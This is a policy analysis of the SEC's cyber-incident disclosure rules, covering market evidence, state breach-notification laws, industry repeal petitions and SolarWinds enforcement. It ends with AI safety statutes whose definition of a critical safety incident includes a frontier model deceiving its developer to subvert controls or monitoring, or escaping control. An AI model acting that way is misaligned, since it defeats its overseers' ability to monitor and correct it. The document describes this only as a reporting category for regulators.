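Event studies can also measure liquidity, which is how easily investors can buy or sell a share without moving its price. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun studied each company's first public disclosure of a hack, using data from before the rule. Share prices fell, trading volume rose as investors sold, and liquidity improved, but these reactions were short-lived. Economists often treat better liquidity as a sign that investors have become less worried about trading with someone better informed. Here, the improvement could also have come from the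 rush of trading.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate and diverged more after breaches between 2005 and 2018. The effect was smaller at companies whose managers gave more guidance about future earnings. This suggests that investors need estimates of a breach's financial effects, which most first reports under Item 1.05 leave out.

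### What a small price move can mean

When a share price barely moves after an incident report, the simplest explanation is that the report contained little news. This was true of many reports from before the SEC's May 2024 guidance, since Debevoise found that few of them identified a material impact. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* also suggests that reports may lack the details that would move prices.

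If so, share prices should have fallen further after Item 1.05 reports once companies moved their less serious incidents to Item 8.01. The returns on the edgar.tools list are consistent with this. The median return after a first report under Item 1.05 was −1.7% before the guidance and about −4.8% between the guidance and November 2025. But these medians come from only 12 and 20 reports, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

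Investors may also have heard the news before the filing. UnitedHealth's second amendment, filed on April 24, 2024, included a press release acknowledging that the stolen data could cover a substantial proportion of Americans. The shares fell only 0.4% over the next five days, but UnitedHealth had issued the press release two days before the filing, so an event study that uses the filing date starts too late. Such a study can show that the filing added little, but not that investors considered the attack unimportant.

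An average can also hide strong reactions in opposite directions. V.F. Corporation disclosed in the last shopping week before Christmas 2023 that a cyberattack had disrupted its online orders, and its shares fell 7.78% that day, according to Intelligize. They rose 11.8% in the five days after its January amendment, which reported no further material impacts. Investors' relief is a plausible reason for the rise, though other news may have contributed. If both filings informed investors, averaging the two returns would hide most of the evidence. A better test would measure the size of price moves regardless of direction, as Haapamäki and Sihvonen did for annual reports, and compare it with the size of moves on ordinary days.

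Sometimes the report is informative but the price hardly moves because the attack did little harm to shareholders. A company may have insurance, or it may make most of its delayed sales later, as Key Tronic expected to. A small reaction then means that the market is working well, because investors have learned that the incident is minor and have no reason to sell.

The harm may also fall on people other than shareholders. AT&T's shares rose by 1.4% in the five days after it disclosed the theft of call records from nearly all its mobile customers. Investors may have judged correctly that few customers would leave and that any legal costs would be small for such a large company. But the share price doesn't measure the danger to a customer whose contacts a criminal could now trace.

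The University of Maryland notes that, besides the event studies, the SEC cited a 2015 paper on why private companies spend too little on cybersecurity. Part of the explanation is that these companies own much of the infrastructure other people depend on, but don't bear the full cost when it fails. A share price reflects only the part of the harm that investors expect the company to pay for. When that part is small, the fall in price after a disclosure gives the company little reason to protect everyone else.

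## Whether disclosure duties changed what companies did

A disclosure rule could improve security even if share prices barely respond to it. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) describes one common rationale for notification laws, that companies will invest in security to avoid bad publicity. Notifying people also costs money, whether or not the share price falls. A company that has to write to a million customers must pay for the letters, a call centre and often credit monitoring.

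These pressures may be too weak to matter, though. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) gives the example of the retailer TJ Maxx. A breach of more than 47 million customer records cost it $178 million, yet a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says the laws are supposed to work mainly through companies' wish to protect their reputation and sales, but that it is far from settled whether they do work. If customers rarely leave after a breach, companies have less reason to fear disclosing one.

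### Comparing states that acted at different times

US states passed breach notification laws in different years between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had just passed one with states that had not yet. Comparing identity theft before and after a law would be misleading on its own, because reports were rising in most years anyway.

Suppose that State A's law takes effect in 2006 and State B's in 2009.

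| | Identity thefts per 100,000 people, 2005 | Identity thefts per 100,000 people, 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| State B | 60 | 70 | +10 |

Identity theft rose in State A, but by less than in State B. The method known as difference-in-differences attributes the gap to the law:

4 − 10 = −6.

Without the law, State A would have had about 90 thefts per 100,000 people, so the law cut identity theft by about 7%. This reasoning assumes that both states would have seen the same increase without the law, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but researchers can check whether the two states followed similar trends before 2006.

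The method can give wrong results when many states adopt laws at different times, because the standard calculation also uses states that already have laws as controls. Suppose nothing else changes between 2008 and 2010, but State A's existing law is still leading companies to improve their security, so its figure falls from 84 to 78. State B's new law works equally well, and its figure falls from 70 to 64. The calculation subtracts State A's fall from State B's, so the estimated effect of State B's law is zero. In 2021 econometricians published methods for detecting and avoiding this error.

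Comparing states is also difficult because breach laws apply based on where the customer lives. A shop in Oregon had to notify its Californian customers even before Oregon had its own law. Many companies in the "control" states, which had no law yet, were therefore already partly covered, so these comparisons understate any effect of the laws.

### Identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues used victims' reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They divided the data into six-month periods, which gave 800 observations across the 50 states. They allowed for differences in income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud and related laws, such as those that let people freeze their credit files.

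In a working version of the study, the estimated effect of breach disclosure laws was a 5.7% fall in reported identity theft, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. When measured as thefts per 100,000 people, the estimated fall was about 4% and was statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual.

Romanosky and colleagues found no pattern to support the worry that states with bad identity theft problems acted first. Chance played a large part in when laws passed. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's law, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error".

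A 5.7% fall would mean about 13,600 fewer reported thefts a year nationwide. The study values this at $87 million, based on an average of $6,383 stolen per victim. But victims themselves lost $422 on average, because banks and shops absorbed most of the cost.

The estimate may be too high. The study describes it as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the data cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. If breaches cause 30% of identity theft, the top of the range the study cites, thefts caused by breaches would have to fall by 19% to reduce the total by 5.7%. That is a large effect to expect from letters that many people ignore. The result also depends on how many years of data are included, since the 2008 version of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, which covered fewer years, found no statistically significant effect.

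Even if the fall was real, it may have happened because customers protected themselves better, not because companies improved their security. If companies had been improving their defences, the effect should have grown over time, but Romanosky and colleagues found little sign of this. They suggest people may have briefly taken more care and then stopped paying attention to the letters. Few people took much care even early on. After a well-known breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring.

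Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used data from many more years. For 2005 to 2010, they found a fall in identity theft of about 5%, close to the original 5.7%. For 2005 to 2019, the estimate shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 2%, so it is consistent with both the original result and no effect.

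They also applied one of the newer methods, which uses only states without a law as controls, and again found no lasting significant effect on identity theft. This weakens the case that the laws had a permanent benefit. But every state had a law by 2018, so the method has too few controls in later years and provides little evidence about the long run.

Averaging over all the laws may also hide differences between them. For example, some require companies to notify regulators, and some let customers sue. Kesari (2024) compared each adopting state with a mix of other states weighted to match its earlier trend in identity theft, and found that whether a law worked depended on its provisions. Romanosky and colleagues had found that stricter laws did no better, but their study combined several provisions into a single measure of strictness.

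### Why breach counts mislead

A notification law changes how many breaches the public hears about. A change in the number of reported breaches therefore doesn't by itself show whether security changed, even though counting breaches might seem a more direct test than counting identity thefts.

A disclosure law can raise the number of known breaches even if it improves security, because companies may also disclose a larger share of their breaches. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 30. A new law leads them to improve their security, so breaches fall to 80, but it also makes them disclose 60% of those. The public now hears of 48 breaches, 60% more than before, although a fifth fewer occurred. Romanosky and colleagues thought this problem serious enough that they didn't use breach counts to judge the laws.

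Vaaler and Greenwood studied breaches from 2005 to 2019, using data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects reports from government agencies and the media. They found no significant change in breaches after states passed disclosure laws. The results were similar when they looked only at healthcare breaches, which mostly come from federal records, and when they excluded breaches reported by state attorneys general. These checks help with changes in who publishes breach data, but they can't correct for companies admitting to breaches they would once have hidden.

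Vaaler and Greenwood's figures don't support their claim to have found a precisely estimated null, meaning a result that rules out any effect large enough to matter. They estimated that the number of breaches fell by 4%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 21% rise. A law that prevented a fifth of all breaches would be a great success, and this study could have missed that effect. For the number of records stolen, their test treated changes of up to almost sixfold as too small to matter.

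Vaaler and Greenwood also checked which comparisons produced the result for stolen records. About 85% of the weight came from comparisons with states that already had laws, which suggested that new laws increased the number of stolen records. Comparisons with states that had no law yet suggested a large decrease. Vaaler and Greenwood saw no sign of bias in this, but we would expect the same pattern if the laws' benefits grew over time and the standard method hid them. The newer method found no significant fall in stolen records either, so the evidence is best described as inconclusive.

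Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, followed individual companies and reached a different conclusion. They found that companies had significantly fewer breaches after notification laws took effect, especially if they relied heavily on sensitive customer data. If the laws made companies report more of their breaches, the number of known breaches should have risen, so a fall is fairly strong evidence that security improved. The main alternative explanation is that companies looked less hard for breaches because they would have to disclose them. But Kim and colleagues also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls, which companies would not do if they were trying to avoid finding breaches.

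### Spending, executives and risk

Other measures of conduct don't rely on breach counts. One is the version of web server software a company runs, which anyone can check from outside. Companies with older versions are more likely to suffer a breach. California's law led companies based there to run software 1.8% to 2.8% newer than they otherwise would have, with the largest effect at big companies. This improvement in security practice was real but small, though the true effect may have been somewhat larger, since many companies outside California also had Californian customers to notify.

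*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that after states passed their laws, companies became more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity and to have a cybersecurity officer. Their cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand for bearing risk, also fell. It fell less at companies that had already taken steps to manage cyber risk, as one would expect if better security explained the fall.

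Three other studies, cited by Mihet et al. (2024), found that the laws increased companies' risk. Companies also held more cash after the laws passed, perhaps to prepare for the cost of a breach, and their audit fees rose by about 6%.

These results are compatible with better security, because a law can make breaches both rarer and more expensive. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million. After a notification law passes, better security cuts the chance to 7%, but a breach would now cost $20 million because of notification letters, lawsuits and bad publicity. The expected loss rises to $1.4 million, so the company's customers are safer even though its shareholders face more risk. It is harder to explain why some researchers found that shareholders' risk fell and others found that it rose. They used different measures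 of risk, so their disagreement doesn't settle whether companies' defences improved.

Schneier's *Security-Breach Notification Laws* describes interviews with seven security officers about what drove security spending at their organisations. The researchers concluded that having to notify the public led organisations to adopt stronger security standards. Seven interviews can't show how common this was, and security officers benefit when laws strengthen their case for a bigger budget. But the officers' account agrees with the measured changes in software and staffing.

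### What is known about the SEC's rule

The SEC's rule is harder to study than the state laws because it took effect for nearly all listed companies at about the same time. Smaller companies had six more months before they had to report incidents, but that is too short to detect a change in how often companies suffer breaches.

The best evidence of a change concerns how companies report incidents. Bell (2026), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, found that after the rule, companies were more likely to report an incident on Form 8-K and disclosed breaches far sooner after discovering them. The first reports were shorter and less specific than before, but more of them discussed materiality and were later updated. These findings don't show that companies became better at preventing incidents.

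No published study appears to isolate the rule's effect on security hiring, insurance, preparation for incidents or breach rates. The University of Vaasa said in a press release about Haapamäki and Sihvonen's research that the main benefits seem to arise inside companies, where the rule has increased documentation and made cyber risks more visible to senior managers. This is plausible, but Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested the text of annual reports and the reactions of investors and analysts, and didn't measure what happened inside companies.

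According to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% in 2021 to 27% in 2025. But companies decide what counts as expertise, so the share could rise because they describe the same directors differently, for example by counting a director's past oversight of an IT department. The SEC's rule can't have caused the increase directly, because the SEC dropped its proposal to make companies disclose directors' expertise. *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) asked the SEC to bring that proposal back.

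Boards were changing before the rule as well. EY found that 81% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed that their audit committee oversaw cybersecurity, up from 61% in 2018, and that every cyber disclosure it tracks had become more common over that period. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), directors reported more confidence in their boards' oversight of cybersecurity, and more of them said they had taken part in training. Ransomware attacks could explain all of these changes, even without the SEC's rule.

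A better test would compare listed companies with similar private ones, which the rule doesn't cover, before and after 2023. It would need a measure of security that doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose, such as insurance claims or the age of their server software.

### Mine safety: a cleaner test

Mining offers such a comparison. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, has required listed companies that own mines to include the mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a Form 8-K when inspectors issue certain serious orders, including an imminent danger order, which requires the company to withdraw miners from the dangerous area. The government already published these records, so the law gave the public almost no new information.

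Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines owned by listed companies with mines whose owners did not have to file financial reports. Injuries and citations for safety violations both fell at the listed companies' mines relative to the others. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports from a working version of the paper, which covered 151 listed owners, that citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%.

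The mines became less productive as they became safer. This suggests that they changed how they worked, perhaps by slowing down or assigning more people to safety, rather than just improving their paperwork.

Moving public facts into a financial report can have this effect because many investors read company filings but few search a mine safety database. Christensen and colleagues found evidence in share prices suggesting that the filings made investors more aware of safety problems. Executives must also sign the annual report, so someone who can fund safety improvements is more likely to learn of a bad record at a remote mine. Unions and journalists can see a company's whole record in one place.

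An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell by only 0.39% on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order. Companies still became safer, so the modest price reactions to cyber incident reports don't rule out that companies changed their conduct.

The mining data were also unusually easy for investors to compare. Government inspectors apply the same standards at listed and unlisted companies' mines, and they visit every underground coal mine at least once a quarter, so the number of citations doesn't depend on how candid the owner is. The filings also use standard categories, which according to the workplace safety magazine ISHN include serious violations, imminent danger orders and the dollar value of proposed fines.

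Item 1C has none of these features; companies describe their own procedures in their own words. To resemble the mining rule, it would need government inspectors to test every company's defences several times a year and publish the number of failures, which companies would then have to copy into their annual reports. The mining study is good evidence that disclosure in financial reports can change conduct when it consists of comparable numbers from an independent inspector, but weak evidence that describing procedures would do the same.

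## What companies, investors and enforcement cases say about the cyber rules

Companies that have filed under the rules know things that outside researchers can't easily measure, such as how a filing deadline affects a team that is still responding to an attack. They also bear the burden of disclosure, while most of the benefits go to others. Their complaints therefore deserve more weight when they include details that others can check.

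The best-organised critics are five associations of banks and securities firms. In May 2025 they asked the SEC to abolish Item 1.05 (SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance*). In April 2026 they repeated the request and asked it to abolish Item 106 as well (SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

Banks differ from most companies that the rules cover because they already report attacks confidentially to regulators, who also supervise their defences. A manufacturer such as Key Tronic has no comparable supervisor, so an argument that the rules are redundant for banks may not apply to it.

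### Public reports and confidential ones

Financial institutions must report cyber incidents confidentially under at least ten separate federal requirements, according to SIFMA. The associations argue that public filings undermine this system. Authorities use confidential reports to warn other likely targets, and a public filing may alert the attackers before those warnings go out.

The SEC responded in 2023 that investors and government agencies need different information. The deadlines also differ. A bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred, while a company has four business days to file with the SEC after it judges an incident material. Regulators should therefore usually hear before investors do, but perhaps not long before, because companies that filed under Item 1.05 in its first year typically did so within a week of detecting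 the incident. The gap may be too short for an agency to analyse an attack and warn others.

Ransomware gangs, however, announce themselves to their victims, so they don't need a filing to learn that they have been noticed. The associations' argument is stronger for quiet intrusions, where a filing could prompt a spy to hide or to destroy evidence.

The same associations have lobbied Congress to preserve a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats with the government and each other, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, told the newspaper that there is a principled difference between confidential sharing and public disclosure, but he thought the associations were wrong to treat one as a substitute for the other. If the SEC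 abolished Item 1.05, a bank's regulator would still hear of a serious attack promptly, but the bank's shareholders might not.

The associations also object that companies must report before they have finished investigating. UnitedHealth's case supports this objection, because the company blamed the wrong kind of attacker in its first filing. The rule reduces this problem by letting companies omit what they don't yet know and add it later, but it can't prevent honest mistakes.

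If a company waited to disclose an attack until it had dealt with it, shareholders could trade for months without knowing about it. Consumer Reports and three other advocacy groups made this point in their *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), citing an IBM estimate that companies take an average of 258 days to contain a breach. About three quarters of that time passes before the company discovers the breach, so the delay would probably be closer to two months, which is still a long time for shareholders to be unaware of a material attack.

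### Delays for investigators

A company that wants to postpone its filing must contact the FBI or another federal agency promptly once it judges the incident material. The Justice Department must then decide before the four-business-day filing deadline, based on what the company has learned so far. SIFMA calls this process too narrow and too complex, especially for small companies, and warns that a government shutdown could leave too few officials to handle requests. Most state breach notification laws make it easier for police to delay a notice.

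These difficulties are real, but the associations cite only their own experience to support their claim that the process fails to prevent harmful disclosures. Figures for how many companies asked for a delay, and how many the Justice Department refused, would be much more persuasive. AT&T did obtain delays, and its customers waited twelve weeks to learn that someone had copied their call records. If delays were easier to get, more people would wait for information they could use to protect themselves.

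Consumer Reports notes that only 28% of ransomware victims in a Ponemon Institute survey had contacted law enforcement, so most had no police investigation to protect. Large listed companies may call the police more often than the organisations surveyed.

### Confusion about what to report

The associations complain that companies still don't know whether to report an incident under Item 1.05, under Item 8.01 or not at all. Consumer Reports replies that the SEC staff's statement of May 2024 largely solved the problem. The mandatory reports became more informative afterward, but the River Financial and Stryker filings show that companies still used the two items inconsistently in 2026. Companies also still ask whether an incident can be material if it has no material impact, a question on which AT&T and the SEC's staff disagreed. The SEC could answer that question by amending the rule rather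 than abolishing it.

The associations instead conclude from the same filings that companies can manage without a mandatory heading, because reports under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025 while companies made greater use of the voluntary Item 8.01. But SEC staff had asked companies to move their less serious incidents to Item 8.01, so the shift doesn't show that companies would disclose serious incidents voluntarily.

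If the SEC keeps Item 106, the associations want it to narrow the definition of a cyber incident, which Item 1.05 also uses. The definition covers any unauthorised event that "jeopardizes" a company's systems or data. The associations say this forces companies to disclose events that never cause loss. That overstates the problem, because a company has to report only those incidents it judges material.

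They have a better case against the phrase "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". The SEC gave examples in 2023, such as many small attacks by one intruder or attacks by several intruders through the same weakness, but it set no time limit. A company that suffers a minor theft every few months can't be sure when the thefts count as one incident.

The associations would replace the definition with one that bank regulators use, which requires actual harm and either a material disruption to the business or a reasonable likelihood of one. That definition would be easier to apply, but it would exclude many thefts of data. The thieves who copied AT&T's call logs didn't interrupt its phone service, so AT&T might not have had to report the theft. Amgen might not have had to report its 2026 incident either.

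### Whether the rule helps extortionists

The associations say that criminals use the rule to extort companies. SIFMA says this has happened "in multiple instances", but the petition cites only one case, that of MeridianLink, which sells lending software to banks.

In November 2023 the ransomware gang BlackCat complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had failed to report the gang's attack on it within four business days. But companies did not have to file such reports until December 18, so MeridianLink had not broken the rule. Even after that date, the complaint would have been valid only if MeridianLink had judged the attack material or had unreasonably delayed doing so. This is the only named example of a gang using the rule to threaten a company, and the threat had no legal basis, though it does show that criminals knew about the rule.

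There may be others that never became public. Erez Liebermann, a partner at Debevoise and a former SEC enforcement official, told American Banker that attackers have cited the SEC's requirements when negotiating with victims. Lawyers in Liebermann's position hear about negotiations that outsiders don't, but they also represent the companies that have to file, and Debevoise helped prepare a letter calling for the rule's repeal. Liebermann's account makes it likely that such threats occur, but it doesn't show how often, or whether any company paid more because of one.

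In theory, the rule could weaken extortionists as well as help them. Consumer Reports argues that a threat to tell the SEC about an attack should be worthless, because the company must report the attack anyway if it is material and has no duty to report it if it is not.

If a company would lose $10 million in business when customers learned of an attack, a gang can charge it up to $10 million to keep the attack secret. That secrecy is worth almost nothing if the company must disclose the attack within days, but the gang can still demand money to unlock files or to refrain from publishing stolen data.

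This reasoning assumes that the company intends to obey the rule. A company that hides a material attack gives the gang something new to threaten it with, and a company that is unsure whether an attack is material may fear an investigation. Liebermann adds that the gang can learn from a filing that its victim considers the attack material. A gang that didn't know whether an outage was costing the company $2 million or $20 million then has a reason to hold out for more.

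That matters only when a company files during negotiations and the gang can't already see the damage. A filing would have made little difference in the Change Healthcare attack, because pharmacies across the country had already stopped processing claims. The rule probably helps some extortionists and hurts others, and nobody has published the ransom payment data that would show which effect is larger.

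### Text that is both generic and revealing

The associations say public incident reports are useful to other attackers too. Dalton thinks it is "a stretch" to call them a roadmap, because a company doesn't have to reveal which weakness the intruders exploited or how they got in. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America, one of the five associations, responded that even a filing with no technical detail could lead AI systems to scan a company for weaknesses while it is struggling to recover.

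American Banker cites research from 2024 and January 2025 that found AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster. That research is too old to answer Dortch, because AI models have since become much better at hacking. A stronger reply is that automated attackers can scan every bank without waiting for a filing, and ransomware gangs already publish the names of many victims. Other attackers would learn the most from a filing when the first intruder had kept the attack quiet.

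In the April letter, SIFMA makes a similar complaint about the annual descriptions in Item 1C, warning that criminals could use them to impersonate the officers responsible for security or to find weaknesses at a company's suppliers. It also says that companies now publish such similar text that investors learn nothing useful from it, which fits much of the measured evidence from the first year.

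These two complaints can both be true of different details in the same section, even though text that every company shares reveals little about any one of them. Suppose a company names its head of security and says that she briefs the audit committee every quarter. An investor can't tell from this whether the company is well protected, but a criminal could use it to write a convincing email to a committee member.

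The harm in that example is small, because anyone can find the names of most large companies' security chiefs online. Item 106 requires companies to disclose the relevant positions and expertise but doesn't require names, so a company can remove the risk by leaving the name out. The SEC could also tell companies to omit such details without dropping the whole section.

The associations' claim about suppliers is weaker. Item 106 requires a company to disclose whether it has processes to oversee risks from its suppliers, but not to name those suppliers. A criminal learns almost nothing from reading that a company has such processes, while investors would learn something important if it disclosed that it had none.

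In the letter, the associations suggest that disclosures have become more alike partly because companies have adopted internal processes to suit Item 106, copying those that their competitors describe. They criticize this because a process that looks good in an annual report may not be the best one for security. But if they are right, the rule has changed what some companies do as well as what they write. This is only the associations' impression, and they give no examples.

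### Whether the older rules would be enough

The associations argue that investors would still be protected without Items 1.05 and 106, because general rules would require companies to disclose material risks and companies could report incidents under Item 8.01. The Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large companies, also criticises the SEC for requiring disclosures on particular topics such as cybersecurity instead of relying on the general test of materiality.

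Investors had that arrangement until late 2023. Companies often took weeks or months to disclose a breach, and Amir and colleagues found signs that companies withheld news of their worst attacks. Companies disclosed breaches much faster after the 2023 rule, but it is less clear that they disclosed more of them. Repeal would therefore probably slow reports more than it would reduce their number.

Goodwin's *Revisiting Regulation S-K* (2026) reports that some commenters on the SEC's wider review of disclosure wanted to keep the cyber requirements. They argued that when companies decide what to include, they tend to leave out information investors want, and what remains is hard to compare. Others wanted the SEC to exempt smaller companies. That would save money for the companies least able to afford lawyers, but the share price evidence suggests that small companies' reports contain the most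 news for investors.

The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members are mostly pension funds and other benefit funds with combined assets of about $5.2 trillion, opposed cutting the overall volume of disclosure. In its letter, *SEC Solicitation of Public Comment on Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), it points out that investors can now use AI to search very long reports. It quotes a congressional hearing at which Representative Bill Foster told the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, that an AI could find a crucial footnote that no human reader would notice. Atkins called this "a good point", but he had also asked whether such disclosures are worth the cost of preparing them.

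AI weakens the argument that long reports overwhelm investors, but it can't help when a company has left out the important facts, which is the main weakness of Item 1C. The Council also favours combining specific requirements, which produce comparable answers, with broad ones that let companies explain their circumstances. That suggestion is more relevant to the problem of missing facts. Item 106 contains almost no specific requirements of this kind because the SEC declined to ask for numerical measures.

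### What the SolarWinds cases taught companies

Companies also learn what to write from the SEC's cases. The most important arose from the attack on SolarWinds, which came to light in December 2020. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's software, and thousands of customers had installed the updates.

In October 2024 four of those customers agreed to pay penalties over how they had described their own break-ins, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

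| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew that intruders had copied gigabytes of its data |
| Avaya | $1 million | It disclosed access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It described intrusions and their risks in generic terms although it knew of a break-in |
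| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of code intruders had taken or how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they had reached |

The SEC penalised Check Point for wording that was too general and Avaya for a statement that was specific but incomplete. Avaya could have avoided the problem by mentioning the files in the same sentence as the emails. Unisys could have written that intruders had taken data instead of warning that they might do so.

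Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They argued that the SEC should treat companies that suffer attacks as victims of a crime, and SIFMA quotes this passage with approval. They also thought the missing details did not matter to investors, and feared that companies would respond by filling their reports with trivia. Their concern is more convincing for Mimecast, which had disclosed the theft of some code, than for Unisys, which had given investors the impression that nothing had happened.

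The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The agency relied heavily on internal messages in which employees described serious weaknesses, and contrasted them with a statement on the company's website that praised its password and access controls.

In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. The judge found that the general warnings in SolarWinds' risk factors were adequate, and accepted that very specific warnings could help attackers. The judge also found that the company's first report of the attack wasn't misleading, given how little the company knew at the time. The judge did let the SEC pursue its fraud claim over the website statement, but the SEC dropped that claim in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

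A cautious lawyer would conclude that companies should avoid boasting about their defences. The legal claim that survived longest concerned the company's concrete statements about its defences, while the court found nothing wrong with its broad warnings. This gives companies a reason to write the general text found in many Item 1C sections. The settlements give them a reason to be more specific once they know that an intruder has got in, but a settlement doesn't bind a court as a ruling on appeal can.

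The SolarWinds case also helps explain the associations' fear that disclosure rules discourage frank discussion inside companies. Consumer Reports answers that SEC staff clarified in June 2024 that companies may discuss an incident privately with suppliers and other outsiders. But an engineer might still hesitate to write "this system is not secure" to a colleague because the SEC may one day quote it. However, the SEC could quote such messages in a fraud case long before it adopted the 2023 rule, and repealing the rule wouldn't change that.

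The associations also worry that shareholders will sue over early filings that turn out to be wrong, and that insurers will use those filings to refuse claims. Under the SEC's 2023 rule, a company isn't liable for securities fraud merely because it fails to file under Item 1.05 on time, though it remains liable for false statements. Consumer Reports cites a security specialist who, as of February 2025, knew of no lawsuit resulting from the rule, but that was too early to be reassuring.

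If the SEC keeps the rules, the associations want it to confirm that an existing legal protection for forecasts covers companies' predictions about an incident. This seems sensible, because investors most need an early estimate of the damage, and a company is more likely to offer one if it won't be sued for an honest error.

All these cases concerned statements companies made before the 2023 rule took effect, so they show little about how strictly the SEC will enforce Items 1.05 and 106. According to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC*, lawyers expect less aggressive enforcement under Atkins but still advise companies to report material incidents accurately and on time.

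### Where the repeal effort stood in December 2026

In January 2026 Atkins ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the set of disclosure requirements that includes Item 106. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he compared their growth since 1982 to a gym locker becoming an AI data centre, and complained that they produced a great deal of immaterial information. The public had until April 13 to comment. Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, not Regulation S-K, but the associations asked the SEC to deal with both together.

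The SEC planned to propose changes to "rationalize disclosure practices" in October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*. On November 13, the SEC published *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal about the pay of executives and directors. Its list of rules to be amended doesn't include Item 106 or mention cyber incidents. By early December, the SEC appears not to have proposed repealing or narrowing either cyber requirement.

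The SEC has shown that it is willing to undo a recent disclosure rule. Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that in May 2026 the agency proposed to rescind all of its 2024 climate disclosure rules. Those rules had never taken effect, so rescinding them would change little for companies. By contrast, companies have been filing under the cyber rules for almost three years, so the SEC has much more evidence to consider, and investors would lose information if those rules were rescinded.

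Some SEC commissioners are sympathetic to the associations. Peirce voted against the cyber rules in 2023 and was part of the commission's Republican majority when American Banker reported on the campaign in 2026. Atkins has declined to require disclosures specific to AI, and the associations cite that decision as a reason to drop those specific to cybersecurity. Companies have to keep filing unless the SEC repeals the rules, which would require it to publish a proposal, invite comments and hold a vote.

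## What AI disclosure laws and proposals ask for

The SEC has no disclosure rule specifically for AI. The most detailed rules come from three US states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union. They are meant to protect the public, so they apply to a developer whether or not it is listed. Incident reports go to government agencies that keep them confidential. In that respect the laws resemble CIRCIA, the reporting law for critical infrastructure, more than the SEC's Item 1.05.

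### Who the state laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced by the online archive AGORA in *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, would need almost four months to do that much computing.

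The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two thresholds. So does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law also starts to apply in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish safety frameworks or hire auditors until 2028.

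All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the states can fine only large developers that fail to do so. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue could train a frontier model, hide an incident and face no fine under any of these laws.

None of the three laws imposes duties on deployers. If a hospital uses a frontier model to help diagnose patients and the model makes dangerous mistakes, the hospital doesn't have to report them under these laws.

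### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in identical words, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
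- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

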